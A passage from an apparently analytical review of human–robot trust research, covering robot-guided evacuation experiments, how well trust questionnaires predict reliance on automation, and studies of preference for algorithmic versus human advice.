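Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between 13 and 47 points (a rough test gives p ≈ 0.004). But the versions differed in more than the stakes. In the survival version, the robot had arms and emergency signs, and the instructions described the maze as a building.

Participants' comments help explain why so many kept a robot that had cost them money. Of the 42 who kept it in the bonus version, 15 were curious, nine thought its help was better than none, six expected it to do better and six had not noticed that it had done badly. The nine's belief contradicted the examples, in which people with a bad robot earned less than people without one. Only about half of all participants in the bonus version named money as their main motive. In the survival version, some compared the task to getting a high score in a video game.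 Robinette and colleagues conclude that cash bonuses may be a flawed way to put people at risk in trust research. A one-dollar bonus is a weak test of that conclusion, but the results do show that real stakes do not always motivate people more than imaginary ones.

Whether the robot wandered or stopped in a corner made no significant difference. That is not surprising, because a participant who followed either robot to the end would probably have run out of time. The maze study did not compare trivial mistakes with dangerous ones, or early mistakes with late ones, though both severity and timing seem to matter. When 154 people worked through an interactive story about a robot, and six others dealt with a physical robot over three weeks, errors damaged trust more if they came at the beginning and had severe consequences.

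### A detour in a simulated office

The maze is a poor match for a building emergency that follows a robot's mistake on an ordinary errand. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) simulated that sequence. A robot on screen led participants to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through and around another room, and participants said whether it had done a good job. They then read that a fire alarm was sounding, that they would not survive unless they got out quickly, and that they could take any path. They had 30 seconds. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a clearly visible sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

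The robot had led 56 people directly to the meeting room, and 71% of them followed it in the emergency, compared with 24% of the 58 people it had led on the detour. Across all groups in the experiment, 126 of the 149 people who did not follow the robot took the nearby marked exit.

In some of the other groups, the robot apologised for the detour or promised to be a better guide, in a speech bubble. Neither message had a significant effect when it appeared immediately after the detour. During the emergency, however, either one raised the share of participants who followed the robot to about the level for the robot that had made no mistake. The message "This exit is closer" also increased the share who followed, although the exit was not closer and participants did not check. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so the messages did more than attract attention.

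These effects may be somewhat exaggerated because the analysis left out people who could not identify the robot's message afterwards. The groups that received a message therefore contained only attentive participants, while the groups that received none were not filtered this way. Even so, one sentence at the right moment seems to have undone most of the damage from the detour. The 24% figure is therefore not a stable measure of how people treat a failed robot on screen, since a small change in what the robot did could move it by tens of percentage points.

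### Smoke in a real building

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports the group's test of the same sequence with a real robot. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them the study's purpose. Each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and, for some volunteers, steered it into the wrong room and around in a circle twice before leading them to the conference room.

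The volunteers then completed a survey and read an article behind a closed door while the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through, marked with exit signs, was in a different direction.

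According to *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it guide them badly. The table compares this result with the simulation results. The office counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Setting | Followed after good guidance | Followed after poor guidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
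| Maze with a cash bonus | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 13 points |
| Maze with simulated survival | 29 of 30 (97%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 47 points |
| Simulated office | 40 of 56 (71%) | 14 of 58 (24%) | 47 points |
| Real building | 13 of 13 (100%) | 13 of 13 (100%) | None |

Each group had only thirteen people, so the data from the building are compatible with the mistake reducing following by up to about 23 points, but they are not compatible with a reduction of 47 points. The mistake therefore almost certainly had a smaller effect in the building than in the simulated office.

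The other 16 volunteers took part in exploratory tests of more obvious failures. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. Computerworld reports that all five people who saw this still followed it in the emergency, though the same article wrongly says that all 26 people in the main experiment had seen the robot fail. In another test, the robot responded to the emergency by directing people to a dark room with furniture piled up inside. Two people followed its directions and two stayed beside it instead of leaving by a fire exit.

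Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited with it and three left through the marked exit. That means 11 of the 16 people in the exploratory tests followed it. Those tests were too small to rank the failures by their effect, but they suggest that people question a robot's directions more readily when it fails during the emergency than when it failed beforehand.

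### Why people followed

Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, predicted that volunteers would refuse to follow a robot that had failed. They define the risk of trusting as the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability, and a recent mistake should raise that probability. Most volunteers noticed the mistake, so inattention to the robot's record can't explain why they followed it anyway.

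The volunteers gave several reasons for following the robot. Some thought the danger was part of the experiment. Others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Many had looked almost entirely at the robot and had not noticed the exit sign. When the researchers asked whether they had trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues interpret this as people inferring their trust afterward from what they had just done.

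On Wagner and colleagues' account, trust requires a choice between relying on the robot and an option that does not depend on it. So if people did not realise they had another way out, they were not deciding to trust the robot when they followed it.

The researchers suggested that the robot may have become an "authority figure", according to Georgia Tech Research Institute. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* similarly proposes that participants believed in the robot's "stated purpose" despite its mistakes, in a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* But the robots in the survival maze and the simulated office also had arms and signs that identified them as emergency guides, so the signs alone can't explain why people followed the real robot so much more often.

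Many volunteers in the real building probably assumed that the researchers running the university study would not let a robot lead them into danger. If so, they were relying on the researchers rather than the robot. The breakdown test complicates this explanation, because an experimenter had told those five people that the robot was broken and they followed it anyway. They may have assumed that somebody had since repaired it.

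The researchers also suggested that the time pressure of an emergency made people more likely to defer to the robot. Wagner and colleagues cite research showing that people in emergencies become passive and willing to accept instructions, perhaps because of stress hormones. They add that people under stress may focus on the most obvious route and ignore the others.

Time pressure may make people more likely to follow a robot that has failed, but the results suggest that it is neither enough to make them follow nor always necessary. Participants in the simulated office could see a 30-second countdown, yet only 24% followed a robot that had taken them on a detour and displayed no message. In the real building, people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic, and some said they did not feel in danger. A real fire would be more frightening than either study, and the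 effects of that much stress remain unknown.

A mistake should make people abandon a robot only if they think they would do better without it, so the same loss of trust can lead them to leave the robot in one setting and follow it in another. Suppose that a person cares only about escaping, and a mistake lowers their estimate of the chance that the robot will lead them out from 90% to 40%. In the survival maze, the examples implied that the chance of getting out alone was about 50%, so this person should now go alone. In a smoky building where they put that chance at 30%, they should still follow the robot.

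This could explain much of the pattern in the table. In the simulated office, a clear sign pointed to a nearby exit and the instructions said that any path was allowed, so *q* was high and few people followed the failed robot. In the building, many people missed the sign, and the way they had come in apparently lay through the smoke. Following the robot may even have been sensible, since its route did lead to an exit. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A first step would be to see which way people go in the same smoke without a robot.

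### How much of the difference comes from the medium

The popular reading of these studies is that simulations mislead. Georgia Tech Research Institute's account encourages this reading by contrasting the building with earlier simulations that lacked "a realistic emergency scenario". Predictions for the building based on the simulated office would indeed have been badly wrong about both the level of compliance and the effect of a mistake.

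But the maze and the building were different experiments. In the maze, participants lost a bonus or a simulated life when the robot failed, and then had to repeat the same task. In the building, the robot wasted a little of their time on a quiet errand, which volunteers may not have considered relevant to how it would perform in a fire. Maze participants also had to say explicitly whether they wanted a robot, after seeing examples of good and bad ones, while volunteers in the building opened a door and found the robot already pointing the way.

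The simulated office removes some of these differences. It had the same kind of detour and robot, and an alarm after the robot had reached the meeting room, yet only 24% of people followed the robot. The task and the type of failure therefore can't be the whole explanation. But differences other than the medium remain. Just before the alarm, the office participants had to judge whether the robot had guided them well, which would have drawn attention to its mistake. They also read that they could take any path. They were paid online workers at their own computers, while the volunteers in the building were mostly students who had come to a laboratory study.

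Details of the scenario can evidently also change on-screen behaviour a great deal. The effect of a failure was 34 points larger in the survival maze than in the bonus maze, though both were on screen. That difference is nearly three-quarters the size of the 47-point gap between the simulated office and the real building. In a later on-screen evacuation, reported in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), a robot pointed one way while a crowd of animated people went another. Participants were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself.

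Other experiments with physical robots suggest that people comply surprisingly often when a robot is in front of them. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Salem and colleagues (2015) in which participants carried out a robot's odd request despite its earlier errors. Similarly, people in the experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues were more likely to carry out an unusual request when the robot was in the room.

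Wagner and colleagues also describe a robot that waited outside a locked university dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups admitted it about 70% of the time, and individuals admitted it about 80% of the time when it was disguised as a food delivery robot. Of the 15 people who identified it as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in. There was no alarm or countdown, so an emergency does not explain why they complied. The robot had also made no mistake, so the study shows that people comply with a suspicious robot but does not show whether they forgive one that has failed.

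A laboratory may also be a poor place to measure the effect of a robot's mistakes. In two laboratory experiments with 160 people in total, a robot's errors had only a weak effect on stated trust and behaviour, and the type of error made no significant difference. If volunteers assume that nothing bad can happen to them, they have little reason to change what they do after a mistake. The building study may have had the same problem, despite the smoke, so its result could overstate how readily people would follow a failed robot in a real fire, while the result from the simulated office could understate it.

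### The same evacuation in virtual reality

A better test of the medium keeps the scenario the same and changes only how people experience it. The 2025 preprint *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated an earlier physical evacuation experiment in a matching virtual building. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plan before they collected the data. In both settings, participants followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of nearer, familiar ones.

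The virtual and physical results closely matched on which exit people chose, how long they took to get out and how much they trusted the robot. Movements recorded in virtual reality also predicted people's paths in the real building, with an average error of 0.42 centimetres. This is strong evidence that people in a simulated emergency do not always treat a robot differently from people in a real building.

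The physical study was probably *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), in which a smoke alarm went off without warning and a robot offered to lead people to a distant exit. About 95% of the 112 participants followed the robot. Such a high rate creates a ceiling effect, so the match does not show that virtual reality would detect anything that makes people hesitate. The match is also imprecise. For example, if 95% of people followed in each setting, with 50 participants in each, the true rates could still differ by about 9 points.

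The replication does not appear to have repeated the 2016 comparison between a robot that had failed and one that had not. It supports the claim that about as many people follow a robot in virtual reality as in a building when the robot has given them no particular reason to doubt it. Whether a mistake has the same effect in both settings is a separate question. Predictions based on the simulated office would have been wrong on both points, since only 71% of people there followed a robot that had made no mistake.

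The result also does not justify online simulations in general. Someone in a virtual reality headset sees a smoky corridor at full size and can look around it. They have also usually come to a laboratory, where they may feel as safe in the researchers' care as the volunteers in the building did. Online participants have neither the full-size view nor researchers nearby. If people follow robots in experiments partly because they trust the experimenters, an online study might not reproduce that behaviour, even though virtual reality would.

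The same research group has designed virtual emergencies that address some of the weaknesses of the building study. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that gives a tour of university buildings and makes two obvious navigation errors before a fire or a shooting begins. Beforehand, the robot tells participants that they can leave by any exit and has them choose one and lead the way out, so people who later follow it past a marked exit can't be doing so because they think the simulation requires it.

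Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, add a group for whom the robot announces the emergency and then switches itself off. This group shows where people go without the robot's advice, which is needed to distinguish trust in the robot from a preference for its route. They report that participants take the virtual shooting seriously and behave much as people did in earlier studies in real buildings. However, every participant sees the robot make navigation errors, so the study can show that people follow a robot after it makes mistakes, but not how many more would have followed it if it had made none.

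To measure how a robot's failure affects whether people follow it in real and virtual buildings, researchers would need four groups, one with a robot that fails and one with a robot that does not in each type of building. The exits and instructions would have to match, and the alternative to following the robot would have to be attractive enough that some people choose it even when the robot has made no mistake. Otherwise everyone may follow the robot in all four groups, and the study would again be unable to detect much of an effect.

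The museum shouldn't assume that visitors will stop following its robot after seeing it make a mistake. The online results suggest that many would stop, but the people in the building noticed the mistake and followed the robot anyway. It would be safer to take a faulty robot out of service and make the exit signs at least as easy to notice as the robot.

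## Choosing between questionnaires and observed behaviour

A live study records what people do with a system, but their trust ratings may not predict that behaviour. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators perform four simulated flight tasks at once. The aviators could hand any task to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance slipped. They answered a questionnaire about their general trust in technology beforehand, and one about their trust in this automation after each of four five-minute trials.

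Neither questionnaire predicted how long the aviators left the automation on, whether they started it unprompted or whether they followed the prompts. The task mattered much more. Aviators handed over resource management without a prompt in 59 of 68 trials, but communications in only 25. They also followed prompts more often when they rated their workload higher. The study is too small to show that trust is irrelevant, since with 17 people a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. Still, the aviators were professionals using working automation, and their trust ratings did not usefully predict who would use it.

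### When stated and behavioural trust diverge

People's behaviour can change without a change in their trust ratings. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an automated aid for identifying colours. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People's use of the aid followed its accuracy, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) similarly reports that making drivers more aware of the situation changed their behaviour but not their stated trust.

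Ratings can also change more than behaviour. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed experiments that varied a machine's reliability and found that greater reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased use. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a qualitative review, concludes that people who report less trust in a system do not consistently rely on it less. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed their choices when those choices had a payoff.

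*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) compared trust in a human partner with trust in a robot. The 400 online participants decided whether to let a partner direct a simulated drone or spend points to steer it themselves. Half believed the partner was a person and half a robot, but software made the partner's decisions in both cases. Those who believed they had a human partner reported more trust (p = 0.01) but did not delegate significantly more often (p = 0.32).

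This evidence of a gap is weaker than it seems. The published test results imply a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations in trust and 0.10 in delegation, each with a standard error of about 0.10, so the two effects may not differ. The study gives better evidence that trust alone doesn't determine delegation. Participants also considered whether the robot was capable and whether it shared their appetite for risk, and a statistical model that included these beliefs explained their choices better than one based only on overall trust.

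People may rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted human experts more than AI but turned to AI more often because of the social barriers to asking an expert. Raising their trust in experts would probably not change which source they turn to more often.

### What the questionnaires ask

The table describes five questionnaires, using information from *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues, 2021) and *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026).

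| Questionnaire | What people rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automated Systems (Jian and colleagues) | A system's qualities and their confidence in it | "The system has integrity" |
| Reliance Intention Scale (Lyons and Guznov) | Their own attitudes and expected behaviour | "I think using the robot will lead to positive encounters" |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI (Schaefer) | How often a robot will do something, from 0 to 100% | "What percent of the time will the robot provide feedback?" |
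| Multidimensional Measure of Trust (Ullman and Malle) | How well words such as "reliable" and "sincere" describe a robot | "This robot is honest" |
| TAIGHA | One piece of health advice from an AI | "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice" |

These trust questionnaires measure different things. Schaefer's mostly has people predict how well the robot will perform, while Lyons and Guznov's comes closer to measuring what they intend to do. Propensity questionnaires, like the one the aviators answered beforehand, measure a person's general tendency to trust technology. Some researchers ask only "Do you trust this robot?" *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes another scale, on which people report how they used an AI system while solving a problem. It distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use.

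Jian and colleagues designed the most common trust questionnaire in AI research to place people on a single scale from distrust to trust. Scharowski (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it on 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and found that separate scales for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single scale. A person can be fairly confident in a system and also wary of it, which a single total would hide.

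Some questionnaire items make little sense to the people answering them. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues showed 78 people a picture of a robot and a text vignette that closely matched the smoke-filled building experiment, including the robot's earlier detour. Each person completed one questionnaire, or one half of Ullman and Malle's, and could mark any item as not applicable to this robot or to robots in general.

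People who rated the robot's sincerity and ethics marked an average of 34% of the items as not applicable to robots in general. Almost half marked "principled" this way, and nine of the 21 did so for "truthful". The average was only 7% for the items about capability and reliability. Nobody marked any item on the other two questionnaires as not applicable to robots in general, but people marked 15% of Schaefer's items as not applicable to this particular robot.

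An ordinary questionnaire would force people to choose a number even when they think an item doesn't apply to robots. Someone who chose the midpoint because they think a robot cannot be truthful would then look the same as someone who thought this robot was moderately truthful. Researchers cannot solve this by deleting a fixed list of items. In a second study, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues added a humanoid robot that played a game, and the number of "not applicable" answers changed, even for items that people had said did not apply to any robot. Overall trust scores hardly depended on whether people had the "not applicable" options, but that doesn't settle what the scores mean. Researchers can offer these options and report how many people use them.

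### What besides trust can produce the behaviour

Observing behaviour avoids problems with the wording of questions, but the same action can have several causes.

| Measure | What researchers count | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the AI's | Reaching the same answer independently |
| Switching | Changes from a different first answer to the AI's | Doubt about the first answer, or second thoughts |
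| Checking | Looks at the machine or the underlying evidence | Spare time, curiosity or a rule that requires it |
| Intervening | Overriding the system or taking back control | Noticing a problem, skill or fear of blame |
| Delegating | Handing over a task the person could do | Heavy workload or low confidence in one's own skill |

When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far people move towards the AI's estimate, known as the weight of advice.

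**Agreement and switching.** If people who already agree with the AI keep their answer, then:

agreement rate = match rate + (1 − match rate) × switch rate

The match rate is how often a person's first answer is the same as the AI's. Someone who matches the AI on 60% of decisions and switches to its answer on 35% of the rest will agree with it 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 74% of the time. Someone who matches it on 80% and switches on only 10% of the rest will agree 82% of the time. Judged by agreement, the second person appears to trust the AI more, despite deferring to it much less. To measure switching, researchers have to ask for an answer before they show the advice, which can change how people respond to it.

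In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more were more likely to follow its verdicts (r = 0.43) and less likely to use the underlying evidence (r = −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But people with more trust also made more use of the AI's explanations, so a researcher who counted reading explanations as checking would have mistaken a sign of trust for distrust.

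Eye-tracking studies also suggest that people who trust automation more look at it less. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* found this across three experiments. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, calculated an average correlation of −0.31, but from only 41 people in two studies. Busy people may look at automation less however much they trust it. In one experiment Patton describes, people with a heavier workload looked less at the automated task even though they trusted the automation less.

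*How Can I Trust You?* describes reliance in a self-driving car as leaving the automation on and monitoring it less. A driver who does not intervene may trust the car, but may also have missed the hazard or not know how to take over. Overriding the system doesn't necessarily show good judgement, because people sometimes override automation that is working correctly. Researchers therefore need to know whether the system was right each time.

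People may delegate to automation because they doubt themselves. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more the further their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own ability. Two people who trust a guide robot equally might therefore act differently because only one of them knows the building.

Trust may relate differently to two kinds of reliance on the same system. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people who reported more trust during training were later more likely to accept the system's signals to let something pass (r = 0.31), but not significantly more likely to act on its alarms.

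### How strongly ratings and behaviour correlate

Kopka and colleagues had 385 people in the UK each read one of 27 medical cases and choose between emergency care, an ordinary doctor's visit and self-care. Participants then saw AI-generated advice, chose again and answered several questionnaires. For the 146 people whose first choice differed from the AI's, the researchers measured reliance by recording who switched to its recommendation.

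| Questionnaire | Correlation with switching | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in this health advice | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| Trust in Automated Systems | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Propensity to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |

Kopka and colleagues' 2025 preprint, an earlier version of the paper, reported a correlation of 0.37 for the health-advice questionnaire. In the published version, this questionnaire's advantage over the general propensity questionnaire is clear (p < 0.001 in a test based on the published correlations), but its advantage over Trust in Automated Systems is less certain (p ≈ 0.09). Even a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in who switched.

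Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found weaker relationships between stated trust and behaviour in *Not All Trust is the Same*. Their 298 participants imagined working in a university support office and judged whether each of 15 students was likely to graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system advised them and was wrong about four students. Half of the participants saw its advice immediately, and the others gave their own answer first. Stated trust had a correlation of 0.25 with agreeing with the advice and, among those who answered first, the same correlation with switching answers.

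People who answered before seeing the AI's advice also showed more overreliance. They were significantly more likely to accept wrong advice than people who saw it immediately, with odds about 1.6 times as high. For example, if half of those who saw the advice immediately accepted a wrong recommendation, about 61% of those who answered first would. But the workflow had no overall effect on stated trust, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference. Trust was higher among people who answered first only when the AI explained its predictions (3.34 against 3.09 out of 5). Without explanations, it was slightly lower (3.20 against 3.25).

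An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that answering before seeing the AI's advice reduced overreliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to advice about it. Some participants would have made the AI's mistakes without its help, which inflates the measured overreliance. This is unlikely to explain the difference between the workflows, because the researchers assigned people to them at random and everyone judged the same cases. However, the stakes were imaginary, and people might defer less if a real student could lose support.

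A review in Patton's doctoral dissertation is the closest thing to a meta-analysis of how stated trust relates to reliance. It lists 25 correlations between stated trust and using or agreeing with automation, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71, with an average of 0.15. The highest is based on only six people. Some participants contribute to several correlations, and one study left out a non-significant result, so the average is a rough estimate. The later review by Patton and Wickens also found a low average correlation.

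Much higher figures usually describe groups instead of individuals. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching, but it first pooled the interactions of all users by level of trust. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual decisions. If the relationship is a straight line and the interactions are independent, the correlation between group averages is roughly:

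grouped correlation = r ÷ √(r² + (1 − r²) ÷ n)

Averaging 100 interactions at each level of trust raises a correlation of 0.25 across single interactions to 0.93. The higher figure may accurately describe how average behaviour changes with trust, but it is little help in predicting what a particular person will do next.

### Why the correlations are low

One reason is measurement error. A measure's reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people, from 0 to 1. Unreliable measures weaken the observed correlation:

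observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of behaviour)

Suppose that trust and reliance truly correlate at 0.60, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90 and the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.30. Unreliable measurement will lower the observed correlation to 0.60 × √(0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 0.31, an effect called attenuation.

The health-advice questionnaire has a reliability of 0.94, but the study measured reliance with one choice about one case. If that choice has a reliability of 0.30, the observed correlation of 0.35 between the two measures corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.66. If its reliability is 0.60, the true correlation is about 0.47. The study cannot show which estimate is closer because no participant made the choice for a second case.

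More decisions help, but 15 may still be too few. In the student support study, participants agreed with the AI 73.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points between participants. If everyone had the same 73.3% chance of agreeing on each of the 15 cases, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.733 × 0.267 ÷ 15) ≈ 11.4 points. That implies a reliability of about 1 − 11.4² ÷ 12.5² ≈ 0.17. The real figure is probably higher, because some cases were easier to agree on than others, which reduces the variation due to chance. Even so, much of the variation between participants may have been noise.

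A correction for attenuation estimates how closely trust and reliance are related, but it doesn't improve predictions. A museum that wants to predict one visitor's choice from one questionnaire still has to use the observed correlation.

A second problem is using a general attitude to predict a specific act. In the health study, the more closely a questionnaire matched the decision, the better it predicted switching. Someone who generally likes technology may still reject advice to stay at home with chest pain. Specific questions do not fully solve the prediction problem, though, as the Hungarian survey on donating social media data showed.

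Questionnaire answers can also correlate with behaviour only if both vary. All 26 people followed the robot through the smoke, so no questionnaire could have correlated with whether they followed. A narrow range of trust weakens the correlation too. If trust and reliance correlate at 0.50 among all visitors, but a study recruits only technology enthusiasts, whose trust has half the standard deviation, the expected correlation falls to about 0.28.

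Finally, reliance has causes other than trust, such as workload, self-confidence and the effort of doing without the system. Improving questionnaires or recording more decisions would not remove these influences. Their strength varies with the situation, which may be one reason stated trust matched people's choices more closely in the survival version of the online maze than in the bonus version.

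### Which measure answers which question

Despite these low correlations, questionnaires are useful because, unlike behavioural measures, they can reveal distrust among people who have no choice but to use a system, and separate trust in a robot's competence from trust in its motives. Distinguishing the two can also improve predictions. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in an AI's competence was the only kind of trust that significantly predicted reliance, although people's initial position predicted it better.

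Questionnaires can detect differences between systems. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes research in which scores on both Jian and colleagues' 12 questions and a three-question version changed with a system's trustworthiness. Scores on the short version also predicted people's intention to rely on the system. That makes questionnaires useful for comparing early designs, or for learning why people dislike one. They are also the natural choice when the attitude itself matters, for example if a hospital wants to know whether patients feel comfortable with a robot.

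Researchers need behavioural measures to find out how many people will follow a robot, leave automation running or accept wrong advice. To study overreliance, they must include cases where the system is wrong. Suppose one person accepts 90% of an AI's correct recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones, while another accepts 75% and 20%. The first relies on the AI more, but the second is much better at telling good advice from bad. Neither a trust score nor an overall agreement rate would show this difference.

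Many studies need both kinds of measure, and the order matters. Answering questions first may change how people behave, which is called the question-behaviour effect. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) investigated it in an AI-supported decision task. People who answer afterwards may infer their trust from what they just did, as some volunteers in the smoke-filled building seem to have done. Researchers can randomly assign people to answer the questionnaire before or after the task, and have another group skip it to test whether the questions affect behaviour.

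The museum should mainly count how many visitors follow the guide robot, including when the robot points away from a clearly marked exit in a safe drill. It should also record where visitors look and whether they notice the exit sign, then ask them why they did or didn't follow the robot. Both a visitor who says "I thought I had to" and one who says "I thought it knew the way" would count as followers, but they need different instructions.

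## Predicting who will use an AI's advice

Suppose a curator expects 40 people on Saturday's tour, and the museum's AI system forecasts 70. A researcher could ask whether the curator would rather get forecasts from the AI or from an experienced colleague. Or the researcher could show the curator the AI's forecast and record how much the curator changes their estimate of 40. Researchers have used both methods to study whether people prefer algorithms to humans, and the two methods often give different results.

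### Choosing an adviser and revising an estimate

In a choice task, people pick a human or an algorithm, for example by deciding whose forecast will determine their bonus. In an advice-taking task, they make an estimate, see some advice and then make a final estimate. Researchers measure the influence of the advice as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

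If the curator settles on 55, the weight is (55 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the curator ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

The measure is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice, and erratic if the two are close. Someone who starts at 68, sees advice of 70 and changes to 66 gets a weight of −1. Researchers usually count negative values as 0 and values above 1 as 1. An average of 0.3 could mean that everyone moves 30% of the way to the advice, or that 30% of people adopt it and the rest ignore it.

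A weight of 0.5 may sound half-hearted, but it is often the best response. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, explain that people who get advice from one randomly chosen person should generally average it with their own estimate. In practice, they move only 30% to 35% of the way. If neither estimate is biased and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination uses:

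best weight = own error² ÷ (own error² + adviser's error²)

Suppose the curator thinks that forecast errors have a standard deviation of 12 visitors for their own forecasts, 11 for their colleague's and 10 for the AI's. They should choose the AI over the colleague every time, but give only slightly more weight to the AI's advice (0.59) than to the colleague's (0.54). A choice task makes this slight preference look absolute, while an advice-taking task would need more than 800 people in each group to detect it reliably, if weights varied as much as they did in Logg and colleagues' first experiment. The two tasks can therefore give different results even when people are perfectly consistent.

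### Preferred advisers are not more persuasive

*Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) compared people's stated preferences for advice with their use of it in two studies of geopolitical forecasting. People said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In the second study, they preferred a hybrid of human and algorithmic advice for both subjects.

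These preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was. When people decided whether to revise a forecast, they responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own view and how confident the adviser was compared with them. A survey of the museum's curators might correctly find that they would rather hear from a colleague, but it would not show whose forecasts will change their minds.

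In most advice-taking experiments, people receive advice whether they want it or not. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two forecasting experiments in which people first had to choose a source and request its advice. They tended to choose hybrid advisers when these were available, as in earlier research. But they revised their forecasts similarly whichever source they chose, and having hybrid advice available did not make their forecasts more accurate.

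The similar revisions are weaker evidence that preferences don't affect persuasion than they seem, because everyone received advice from the source they chose. Suppose half the participants prefer humans and half prefer algorithms, and everyone gives advice a weight of 0.5 if it comes from their preferred source and 0.3 if it comes from the other. If they all choose their preferred source, the average weight will be 0.5 for both humans and algorithms, even though preferences strongly affect how much weight people give to advice. Researchers could detect this effect by sometimes giving people advice from the source they did not choose. Himmelstein and Budescu's studies are a better test of whether preferences affect persuasion, because people did not have to request advice from their preferred source.

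The 2025 experiments are more informative about cost. When advice had a price, people requested it more selectively, and their accuracy improved more when they did. They may have saved their requests for the questions they found hardest. Paying may also have made them take the advice more seriously, since Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people used advice more if they had paid for it. Either way, a trial with free, instant advice will probably overestimate how often people request it when doing so takes money or time.

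### Does the task explain the contradictions?

Forecasting research had produced contradictory findings about the effect of telling people how earlier forecasts turned out. In some studies, people preferred algorithms until they received this feedback and then preferred human judgement. In others, feedback had the opposite effect.

Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that the studies differed in both the task and the type of forecast. The studies in which feedback favoured humans used choice tasks and cue-based forecasts, which combine several facts about a case, such as a student's test scores and attendance. The studies in which feedback favoured algorithms used advice-taking tasks and time series, such as the museum's visitor numbers over the past two years. Either difference could have caused the contradiction.

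Harvey and De Baets therefore ran a choice task with time series.

| Kind of forecast | Choice task | Advice-taking task |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-based | Feedback favours humans | The missing comparison |
| Time series | Feedback favours humans (the new experiment) | Feedback favours algorithms |

The contradiction disappeared, which suggests that the task caused it. An advice-taking experiment with cue-based forecasts would complete the comparison. If feedback favoured algorithms there too, this explanation would be much stronger.

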